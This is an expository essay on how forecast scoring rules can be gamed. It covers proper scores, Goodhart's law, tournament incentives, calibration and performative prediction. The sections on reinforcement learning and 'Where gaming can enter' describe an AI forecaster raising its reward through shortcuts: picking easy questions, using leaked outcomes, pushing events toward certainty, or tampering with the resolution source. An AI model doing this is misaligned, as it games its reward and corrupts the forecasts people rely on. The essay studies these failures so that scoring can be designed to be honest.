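# Forecasts as Optimisation Targets: How Scores Distort Predictions and How to Keep Forecasting Models Honest

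## Forecasts, scores and Goodhart's law

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a government will fall before the end of the year. Meteorologists, epidemiologists and banks use such forecasts, amateurs compete at making them on public websites, and AI language models now produce them too. A single forecast can almost never be marked right or wrong. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the day should stay dry three times in ten, so one dry day doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Judging a forecaster therefore means collecting many forecasts, waiting for the outcomes and summarising the record as a number.

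Meteorologists noticed early that scoring forecasts can distort them. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote that forecasters may start "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", but thought finding one difficult or even impossible in general. For forecasts stated as probabilities, Brier proposed a score that forecasters still use.

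### Belief, report, score and reward

This section distinguishes four quantities. The *belief* is the probability the forecaster actually assigns to the event, given what it knows. The *report* is the probability it states. The *score* is the number a fixed formula gives the report once the outcome is known. The *reward* is whatever the forecaster receives for the forecast, which may be money, a place in a ranking or, for an AI model in training, the quantity that training is meant to increase.

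Forecasters' reports differ from their beliefs for ordinary reasons. A weather presenter who thinks the chance of rain is 70% may say 90%, because viewers more readily forgive a false alarm than an unexpected soaking. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, used "consistency" to mean the match between a forecaster's judgment and the stated forecast. Murphy distinguished this from quality, the match between forecasts and what happened, and from value, the benefit to people who act on the forecasts.

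Rewards can diverge from scores just as easily. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a weather forecaster whose bonus depends on a score. If the bonus is proportional to a sound score, the forecaster earns the most on average by being honest. If the forecaster gets the bonus only when the score passes some threshold, honesty is generally no longer the best strategy, even though the score has not changed.

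It is natural enough to think that a person's report has a belief behind it, but for an AI model this is an assumption. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) openly assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the model, and they call its reports honest when they match those beliefs.

### Two scores, worked through

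The Brier score of a yes/no forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for both possible outcomes, which doubles the score and gives a range from 0 to 2. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0, with no lower limit. Both scores are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

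Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and who can either say so or exaggerate to 90%.

| Score | Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected, at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier (lower is better) | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Log (higher is better) | 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Log (higher is better) | 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

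The last column is the average of the two scores, weighted by the belief. Under the Brier score, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and the exaggerated one has 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Exaggerating gives the better score seven times out of ten, but the larger losses in the other three cases outweigh the gain. A report of 100% would raise the expected Brier loss to 0.30, and its log loss would be infinite the first time the event failed to happen.

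Some plausible scoring formulas reward dishonest reports. One example is the plain distance between report and outcome, without the square. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports q would have an expected loss of 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls until q reaches 1. The forecaster would therefore expect a better score from reporting 100% than from honestly reporting 70%.

### Why the Brier score is proper

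A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the one that equals the forecaster's belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the short derivation for squared error. Write p for the belief and q for the report:

Expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster's report does not affect the first term of the last line. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. For a forecaster who believes 70% and reports 90%, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the difference between 0.21 and 0.25 in the table.

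The log score is also strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one loss as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. This loss depends only on whether the reported probability was on the correct side of 50%, so someone who believes 70% gets the same loss whether they report 70% or 90%.

The derivation holds p fixed while q varies, so it assumes that the report cannot affect the event. This assumption is safe for rain. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that earlier work on proper scoring rules relied on the same assumption, and they describe a case where it fails. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. Such a forecast is *performative*, meaning that publishing it changes the probability of the event, so p depends on q.

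Even where the assumption holds, the term p(1 − p) remains. An honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25 on an event with a 50% chance, 0.21 at 70%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A forecaster who answers only near-certain questions will therefore have a better average score than one who answers hard questions, even if both are equally honest and skilled.

Aldous notes that this term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it drops out of any comparison between them. When the questions differ, it affects the comparison. MacKay compares a place where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on one day in ten. A forecaster who knows only the local frequency scores 0.25 in the wet place and 0.09 in the dry one. Dividing each score by its local baseline to correct for this also rescales the differences that come from skill, and MacKay concludes that there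 is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments on different sets of events.

### Calibration and what it leaves out

Forecasters are *calibrated* if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) uses the example of a neural network that assesses tumours. If the network is calibrated, 40% of the tumours to which it gives a 40% chance of malignancy are malignant, and a doctor can take the figure at face value.

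Calibration is worth having, but a calibrated forecaster can still know very little. In the town where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster says 50% every morning. Another says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella. The first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. In Brier's own data, ten actual forecasts for a period with rain on three occasions out of ten scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale, while a flat 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

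Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way to decompose such a score. The expected score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how far the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty of the events. For the second forecaster in the wet town, that is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09.

Calibration alone is also a poor target. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups events by their forecast probability, compares that probability with how often the events in each group happened, and averages the gaps. Hartline and colleagues imagine many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If a forecaster ignores all the evidence and says 50% every time, the error shrinks towards zero as the events accumulate. A forecaster who knows and reports every true probability almost never gives the same number twice, so each group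 holds a single event, whose frequency can only be 0 or 1. The better-informed forecaster therefore gets a much larger measured error, of at least one third.

Hartline and colleagues prove that the existing calibration measures share this problem. On these measures, a forecaster could replace all its reports with their average and never look less calibrated. They construct a measure without the defect. It splits the reports into two bins at a random cut-off, squares the total error in each bin, and averages over all possible cut-offs. When the forecaster submits all its reports in one batch, reporting truthfully gives the lowest expected error.

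### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The forecaster who says 50% every time illustrates, on a small scale, *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the very measures the banks had picked.

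In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies this paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart meant the remark as a throwaway line and based it on limited observations. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. The social scientist Donald Campbell probably had the idea before either of them, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020).

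Neither wording explains how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart can occur even when nobody misbehaves. Any imperfect measure reflects both the goal and noise, so selecting the highest values also selects for noise. Aldous showed this by simulating forecasting tournaments with 300 entrants and 100 questions, in which the entrants' typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best never won.

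The reason is clearest when every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster then totals exactly 25 points of squared error. An entrant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, but has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster by luck, and with hundreds of such entrants at least one will. The effect weakened when Aldous removed the near-perfect entrants. Entrants in the model also err independently, whereas real people with the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, so the size of the effect in actual tournaments is uncertain.

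In the *extremal* kind, the link between measure and goal holds over the ordinary range but fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. Forecast scores can fail the same way. When records are middling and the questions are mixed, a lower Brier score is a fair sign of skill, but a score very near zero over hundreds of questions more likely means that the questions were trivial or that the forecaster had seen the answers.

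*Causal* Goodhart occurs when people act on a measure and their actions change what it was tracking. For example, an energy company may have an excellent model of wind speeds on an empty hillside, fitted to years of records. If the company relies on the model and covers the hillside with windmills, the windmills will slow the wind and the forecasts will be too high, although the model was correct for the empty hillside.

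The *adversarial* kind involves a second party with aims of its own. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs a tournament on football championships, where the organisers want good probabilities and the players want to win. MacKay notes that a player in second or third place near the end does best to gamble, for instance by stating 100% for a team they rate at 55%. The leader has the opposite incentive. When MacKay was ahead with a few games left, the sensible course was to replace the calculated probabilities with more cautious ones. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been submitting all along.

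Manheim and Garrabrant also place the "cobra effect" here, named after a possibly legendary story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, an employee paid a bonus for accurate predictions could forecast that a project will finish late and then work slowly.

### Reinforcement learning

With AI forecasters, the pressure to raise the score often comes from *reinforcement learning*, a method of training by trial and reward. The model receives an input and produces an output, and some procedure assigns the output a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make outputs with a higher reward more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. For a forecasting model, the input is a question, the output is a probability (usually with some reasoning before it), and the reward comes from the score once the outcome is known.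 The method is appealing because nobody has to specify how the model should raise its reward, but this also means that the algorithm reinforces whatever led to high reward, whether better analysis or a shortcut. The first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word of existing text, also uses a log score as its objective, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. It carries less of this risk because no prediction can alter text that is already written.

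### Where gaming can enter

A forecaster can change the expected Brier loss, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², in three ways, where p is the forecaster's belief and q is the reported probability. One is to change q. If p is fixed and the reward is proportional to a strictly proper score, reporting anything other than p lowers the expected reward. A prize for first place, a threshold for a bonus or a target based on calibration alone makes it possible to gain by misreporting.

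The score also depends on the choice or content of the questions. A forecaster who is free to choose can fill its record with events close to 0% or 100%, where p(1 − p) is tiny. In tests on past events, *leakage*, meaning information about the outcome that reaches the forecaster, has much the same effect, because a forecaster that has seen the answer is nearly certain of it and can report that belief honestly.

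The remaining way to improve the score is to influence the event or its measurement. A forecaster with some influence over the world can push the event's probability p towards 0 or 1 and then report it accurately. It can instead tamper with the *resolution source* (the instrument, document or authority that settles the question), for instance by warming the thermometer at the official weather station.

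## Proofs about scores when the forecast cannot affect the event

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. For each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day, Finley stated whether conditions were favourable to tornadoes. Nothing Finley wrote could make a tornado more or less likely. The results looked superb, with more than 95% of the forecasts correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the counts for the three months:

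| | Tornado followed | No tornado followed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after the results came out, G. K. Gilbert noted in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

The difference comes from the 100 tornado warnings, of which 28 were right and 72 wrong. A warning raises the expected percentage correct only if a tornado is more likely than not, so a forecaster trying to maximise that percentage would have issued almost none. Finley issued them anyway, so nobody had gamed the measure, even though it was a bad one.

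Critics soon proposed better measures. Gilbert's measure subtracted the hits that a forecaster would get by chance. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which gives 0.52. Always saying "no tornado" scores zero on both measures, so Finley had some skill. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives a third measure, on which the forecasts were 36% more accurate than chance.

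Peirce's measure also distorts warnings. It adds 1/51 for a hit and subtracts only 1/2,752 for a false alarm, so a forecaster who wanted the highest value would warn whenever the chance of a tornado was above about 1.8%, its overall frequency in the data. A strictly proper score of stated probabilities avoids both problems. Forecasting platforms have used such scores for years, but they usually average them, rank people by them or compare them with a crowd's, and each of these steps can remove the guarantee that honest forecasts get the best expected result.

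### Questions that can close early

Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site that runs on Cultivate Labs software. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that its scoring rule was not proper. The site gave each forecaster a Brier score for every day. For someone who forecast from the start, it averaged these scores over the days from the question's opening to its resolution. Although each daily score is proper, the average is not, because the number of days in it depends on what happens.

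Suppose a question is due to stay open for a year. A forecaster believes that the event has a 10% chance of happening, and that if it happens, it will happen after exactly two weeks. The forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and 0% from then on. If the event happens, the question closes after two weeks, so the average loss is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, the question stays open for all 52 weeks. The loss is then q² for the first two weeks and zero for the other 50, so the average loss is q²/26.

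Expected loss = 0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

This is lowest at a report of about 74%. The honest report of 10% has an expected loss of 0.081, and the dishonest one 0.026. The distortion grows as the early window shrinks. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance afterwards, the best report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but this is a slip, and their own formula gives the lower figure.)

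The site can fix this by dividing by the planned length of the question, whether or not the question closes early. The two weeks then count for 2/52 in both cases, and the best report is 10% again.

The flaw's effect on real forecasts is harder to determine. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's probability was too high at first, as we would expect from the flaw. They doubt that anyone inflated it on purpose, and a single question is weak evidence. They also suspect that the flaw made "extremising" look better than it was. Extremising means pushing a crowd's average forecast towards 0% or 100%, and it helped the Good Judgment team win a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In one of their examples, the honest report is 60% and the best-scoring one is 75%. They guess that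 the flaw had little effect on the team's results, since its lead over its rivals was much larger than the distortion in their examples.

The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem during the IARPA tournament and that the other participants had voted to keep the rule. It also said that it used a proper rule on its private platform for "Superforecasters", the people it selects for their forecasting records.

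Metaculus handles early closing correctly. It announced a fix in 2016, in *New scoring system*. Its current rules, in the *Scores FAQ*, score the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero and include it in the average. New users often complain that they got a small score for being right. Metaculus answers with the example of a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can resolve early only if the answer is "yes", so without the zeros a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its public rule since 2021.

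### Prizes for the top places

Most contests rank forecasters by score and reward the ones at the top. Suppose eleven forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the organiser gives a single prize for the best Brier score, breaking ties at random. If everyone reports honestly, each has a 1 in 11 chance of the prize, or about 9%. If one forecaster reports 100%, they win outright whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. This raises their expected loss from 0.24 to 0.40, but the prize does not depend on expected loss. Even a report of 0%, which favours the less likely outcome, would win 40% of the time.

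Once the others see this, they will want to do the same. If all eleven report 100%, they tie and each is back to a 1 in 11 chance, while anyone who switches to 0% wins 40% of the time. The reports stop changing when seven are at 100% and four are at 0%. The seven forecasters then have an 8.6% chance each and the four have 10%, and nobody can gain by changing alone. All eleven reports now badly misstate what the forecasters believe, but the average report, 64%, is close to what everyone thinks.

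Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, cite a model by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports. Whether or not gaming improves the average, it is a problem for an organiser who wants to know what each person believes or who the best forecaster is.

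People do play contests this way. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest on US college basketball run by Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. Landgraf modelled the games, then modelled what the other entrants were likely to submit, and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The incentive to distort forecasts weakens as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind every question faced 30 rivals over five questions about quantities. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five. When the forecaster distorted only one question, most of the benefit disappeared once the tournament had about ten questions.

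The distortion does not always push forecasts towards the extremes. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that a forecaster who is much better than the rest should move their reports towards the others', even over a large number of events, because a favourite benefits when luck has less effect on the result. MacKay did the same when leading the football tournament. The paper also finds that two contestants stay approximately truthful if both think they can win but are uncertain enough about the result.

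Witkowski and colleagues prove that no formula for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best unless it uses chance. Once the other reports are in, each report a forecaster could make on a yes/no event leads to a win or a loss if the event happens and a win or a loss if it does not, which gives four possible combinations. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so different reports must lead to the same combination, and some forecasters lose nothing by misreporting.

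Their remedy is a lottery, in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters, and a score of 1 minus the Brier loss:

Chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, and their chance of winning rises linearly with their own score. They therefore maximise that chance by maximising their expected score, which means reporting honestly. Among the eleven forecasters, the one who reports 100% now has an expected score of 0.60, against 0.76 for the others, so their chance of winning falls from 9.1% to 7.6%.

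The winner still depends largely on chance. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with n forecasters nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 18% when n is 11. If one of eleven forecasters knows the outcome in advance and the other ten honestly say 60%, the one who knows wins 11.3% of the time, against 8.9% for each of the others. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other truthful contest is better at picking the more accurate one. The method also needs a score with upper and lower limits, which rules out the log score.

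With many questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. But by a rough calculation, the all-knowing forecaster in the example would need about 350 questions to have an even chance against the other ten. The proof of honesty also requires that forecasters can learn nothing about one question from the answer to another, which would fail for a set of questions on the same election, for example.

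Organisers have mostly used less exact methods. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, replied to Sempere and Lawsen on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreeing that top-heavy prizes distort forecasts. He wrote that the company had tried awarding prizes by lottery, which seemed "somewhat helpful". Sempere and Lawsen add that a lottery for prize money does little if people mainly want to be known as the winner.

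Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided its tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, with nothing for a negative total. Under the earlier rule, payouts grew exponentially with the score. Metaculus calls the new rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because the expected square of a total equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Over n independent questions, the squared mean grows roughly with n² and the variance only with n, so a skilled forecaster has less to gain from adding variance as n grows. But a forecaster with no edge has a mean near zero and can still gain from a gamble.

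### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

On most platforms people choose which questions to answer, and Sempere and Lawsen calculate how strongly an average Brier score rewards choosing easy ones. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier loss of 0.09, the expected loss for an honest expert on questions with a 10% or 90% chance. Any question with a true probability between 10% and 90% will, on average, worsen this record, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly. A forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen it whatever happens. For example, a forecast of 40% has a loss of 0.16 even if the event does not happen.

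The usual solution is to score forecasters by the difference between their own loss and the crowd's on the same question, which cancels out the question's difficulty. Honest reporting is still optimal on any question a forecaster answers, because their own report does not enter the crowd's score. But if the site averages these differences, forecasters can still raise their score by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event will not happen. Reporting 0% improves on the crowd by only 0.0025, while good forecasters, in Sempere and Lawsen's experience, beat the crowd by an average of 0.05 or more. This correct and useful forecast would therefore lower a good forecaster's average.

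Adding up the differences instead of averaging them solves this, because every expected gain then raises a forecaster's expected total. According to BenRoesch, Cultivate Labs typically adds up relative scores this way, which gives people a reason to answer whenever they think they can improve the crowd's forecast. BenRoesch also thought getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem than which questions they chose.

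A total score gives forecasters an incentive to answer every question, though, and the easiest way to do that is to copy the crowd. If the site compares each person's loss with the average loss of the other forecasters, copying their average forecast improves the score whenever they disagree. Suppose two others say 20% and 80%, and the event happens. Their losses are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Someone who copies their average forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25, which is 0.09 better. The gain is the same if the event does not happen. It equals the variance of the other forecasts, so the copier doesn't need to know anything about the question. If the site instead compares each person with the crowd's combined forecast, copying that forecast scores exactly zero.

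Metaculus has used both kinds of baseline. Its older tournament rule compared forecasters with the median forecast, so a bot that copied the median would score zero. In late 2023 the site began to replace this rule with the "Peer score", the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. The crowd's combined forecast usually has a positive Peer score. To limit copying, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

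Scores that compare forecasters with each other can also discourage them from sharing information. The Peer scores of all participants on a question add up to zero, so a forecaster who explains a good argument to the others loses part of their own advantage. One of the ten best forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had come to comment less because "it's better for me not to share". In principle, a forecaster could also open puppet accounts and submit bad forecasts from them to make their own look better. On the hoarding of information, BenRoesch replies that forecasts on the company's platforms are public. Everyone can therefore see a forecaster's number, even if the forecaster withholds the reasons for it or gives misleading ones.

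Forecasters with these incentives still report honestly on each question they answer, but the incentives change which questions they answer, what they tell each other and how much of the crowd's forecast just repeats earlier forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen propose a rule that also pays each forecaster for the accuracy of the crowd as a whole. It would reward sharing information, but it is unattractive to funders because the organiser could not fix the size of the prize fund in advance.

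### Calibration without knowledge

An organiser who replaces rankings with a check that each forecaster is calibrated may pass forecasters who know nothing about what produces the events. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a proof that such a forecaster can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever the events turn out to be.

The forecaster needs some randomness to guarantee calibration. An opponent who controls the weather and sees each forecast first could send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Forecasts below 50% would then always be too low and the rest too high, so no forecaster could be calibrated against this opponent. The strategy fails if the forecaster picks at random between two neighbouring values and the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing which one came up.

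Later work simplified the method. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced *defensive forecasting*, in which each forecast is chosen to correct the errors of earlier ones. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, begin with an easy target, requiring only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of the event. To predict rain, the forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, counting a rainy day as 1 and a dry day as 0. If the total is above zero, past forecasts were too low, so the next forecast is 100%. Otherwise the next forecast is 0%.

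| Day | Total before | Forecast | Weather | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | Rain | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | Rain | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | Dry | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | Rain | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | Dry | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | Dry | 0 |

From the second day on, the rule only repeats the previous day's weather. After six days its average forecast is 50%, which exactly matches the share of days with rain. But its average Brier loss is 0.67, far worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every day.

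A line of algebra shows why the match is no accident. Write S for the total so far and e for the day's error, the outcome minus the forecast:

New total squared = S² + 2Se + e²

When S is positive, a forecast of 100% prevents e from being positive, and when S is negative, a forecast of 0% prevents e from being negative. The middle term is therefore never above zero, so the square of the total grows by at most 1 a day. After T days, the average forecast is within 1/√T of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather. For this rule, the gap is in fact at most 1/T.

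Matching the overall frequency is a much weaker condition than calibration. The forecasts in the table match it, yet it rained on one of the three days with a forecast of 100% and on two of the three with a forecast of 0%. To achieve calibration, the forecaster computes a separate total of past errors for every possible forecast, giving more weight to errors made at similar forecasts. On day 7 this total is positive near 0%, where past forecasts were too low, and negative near 100%, where they were too high. The forecaster reports the value at which the total crosses zero, which is exactly 50% with the weights that Perdomo and Recht use. The forecast for day 8 is then 75% if it rains on day 7 and 25% if it stays dry. When there is no crossing, the forecaster reports 0% or 100%, as in the simple rule.

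At the crossing, the middle term of the algebra is zero whatever the weather, so the errors again grow slowly. A forecaster who follows the rule from the start has an average calibration error of at most √(2/T) after T forecasts, or about 0.014 after 10,000. This bound is for a slightly weaker kind of calibration that treats nearby forecasts as almost the same, so it holds even against the opponent who controls the weather. To get ordinary calibration, the forecaster randomly rounds each forecast to a neighbouring point on a grid. With grid points 5 percentage points apart, 89% becomes 90% four times in five and 85% otherwise.

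Perdomo and Recht do not see any of this as cheating. They argue that once people have chosen how to judge forecasts and what to compare them with, making good forecasts is mostly careful bookkeeping. The same method also gives near-optimal algorithms for several standard problems in machine learning. They write that calibration lets people read a forecast as a frequency but otherwise "doesn't mean much".

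In their most extreme example, a forecaster must name a level that the outcome will stay below 90% of the time. The forecaster can meet this target without looking at the data by naming the highest possible value nine times out of ten and the lowest possible value the tenth time.

### Proper scores and understanding

Perdomo and Recht apply the same argument to the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster sees the forecasts of N experts before making its own on each of T questions. A version of defensive forecasting guarantees that its average Brier loss is at most ln(N)/(2T) higher than the best expert's, again for any sequence of events. With ten experts and 100 questions, the gap is at most 0.012. The forecaster does not need to know in advance which expert is best.

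In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, a post from a graduate course on forecasting, Recht (2026) argues from such results that someone who understands a system should be able to predict it, but that mathematics can prove the converse false: predicting a system does not require understanding it. The usual advice to forecasters is to find similar past events, compute how often they turned out a certain way and adjust the figure slightly for new information. Recht thinks a computer could do this with no knowledge of the subject. Recht calls calibration checks and proper scores "gameable" because a forecaster can maximise them without a "world model".

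This is right for calibration, since the method works with no information at all. For proper scores, "maximise" is too strong, because the guarantee is only relative to a comparison. Suppose it rains exactly every second day. If the only available expert says 50% every day, the bookkeeping forecaster is guaranteed nothing better than that expert's loss of 0.25. If we add a second expert who always predicts the opposite of yesterday's weather, and so is never wrong, the forecaster is guaranteed an average loss of at most 0.0035 over 100 days. This nearly perfect score requires no understanding of why the weather alternates, but someone had to include the alternating pattern among the candidates. Perdomo and Recht likewise write that no one can guarantee in advance that the comparison is a good one.

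Recht is therefore right that a good Brier score does not prove understanding. Unlike a good calibration record, though, it is evidence that useful information went into the forecasts. Strict properness is a narrower claim than either of these, since it applies only to forecasters who have a belief to report. The defensive forecaster who says 75% on day 8 has no belief about the weather and is only reporting the point at which past errors balance.

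## Proofs about forecasts that affect the event

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. He held that a forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount this argument in *Performative Prediction* (2023) and give modern examples. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it.

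A formal reply came in 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, asked whether a forecast could change the outcome and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity. Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

### When an accurate public forecast exists

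Write q for the published forecast and f(q) for the outcome that follows, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is accurate if f(q) = q, and q is then called a *fixed point*. The 1954 papers proved that a fixed point exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and f is continuous, that is, if a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

For a single quantity, the proof can be drawn in a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of f runs from the left edge to the right edge, so if it is continuous and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making an accurate private forecast, one that has no influence because nobody hears it.

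However, the proof does not show how to find the accurate forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know f, including how much people will believe the forecast, because a half-believed forecast has a different fixed point from a fully believed one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

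Continuity can also fail, because people often act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylised case. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% then leads to few cases, and any forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so no forecast is accurate. (A separate forecast for each policy would avoid this trap.)

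A forecaster can handle such jumps by randomising. In the Covid case, a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and 51% will see many cases half the time, which nearly matches the average forecast. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that this works in general, however abruptly people respond. The method is the defensive forecasting of the previous section, whose guarantee still holds when the public sees each forecast and reacts to it. The forecaster doesn't need to know f in advance, which partly answers Palacio-Vera. But the forecaster has to publish many forecasts and observe the outcomes while people keep responding in the same way, so the method doesn't help with a single election or a single bank.

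### Why the best-scoring report is inaccurate

Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020, in the paper that named the field *performative prediction*. They distinguished two properties that coincide when predictions have no influence. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data produced by using that model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when every model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two corresponding ways to lower the loss, which are learning to fit the world as it is and steering the world to a state where the loss is smaller.

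The usual proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty assumes that the forecast cannot affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, f(q) is the probability that the forecaster assigns to the event after reporting q. The forecaster knows f, but the person asking for the forecast does not. A report q is honest if it is a fixed point of f, meaning that f(q) = q.

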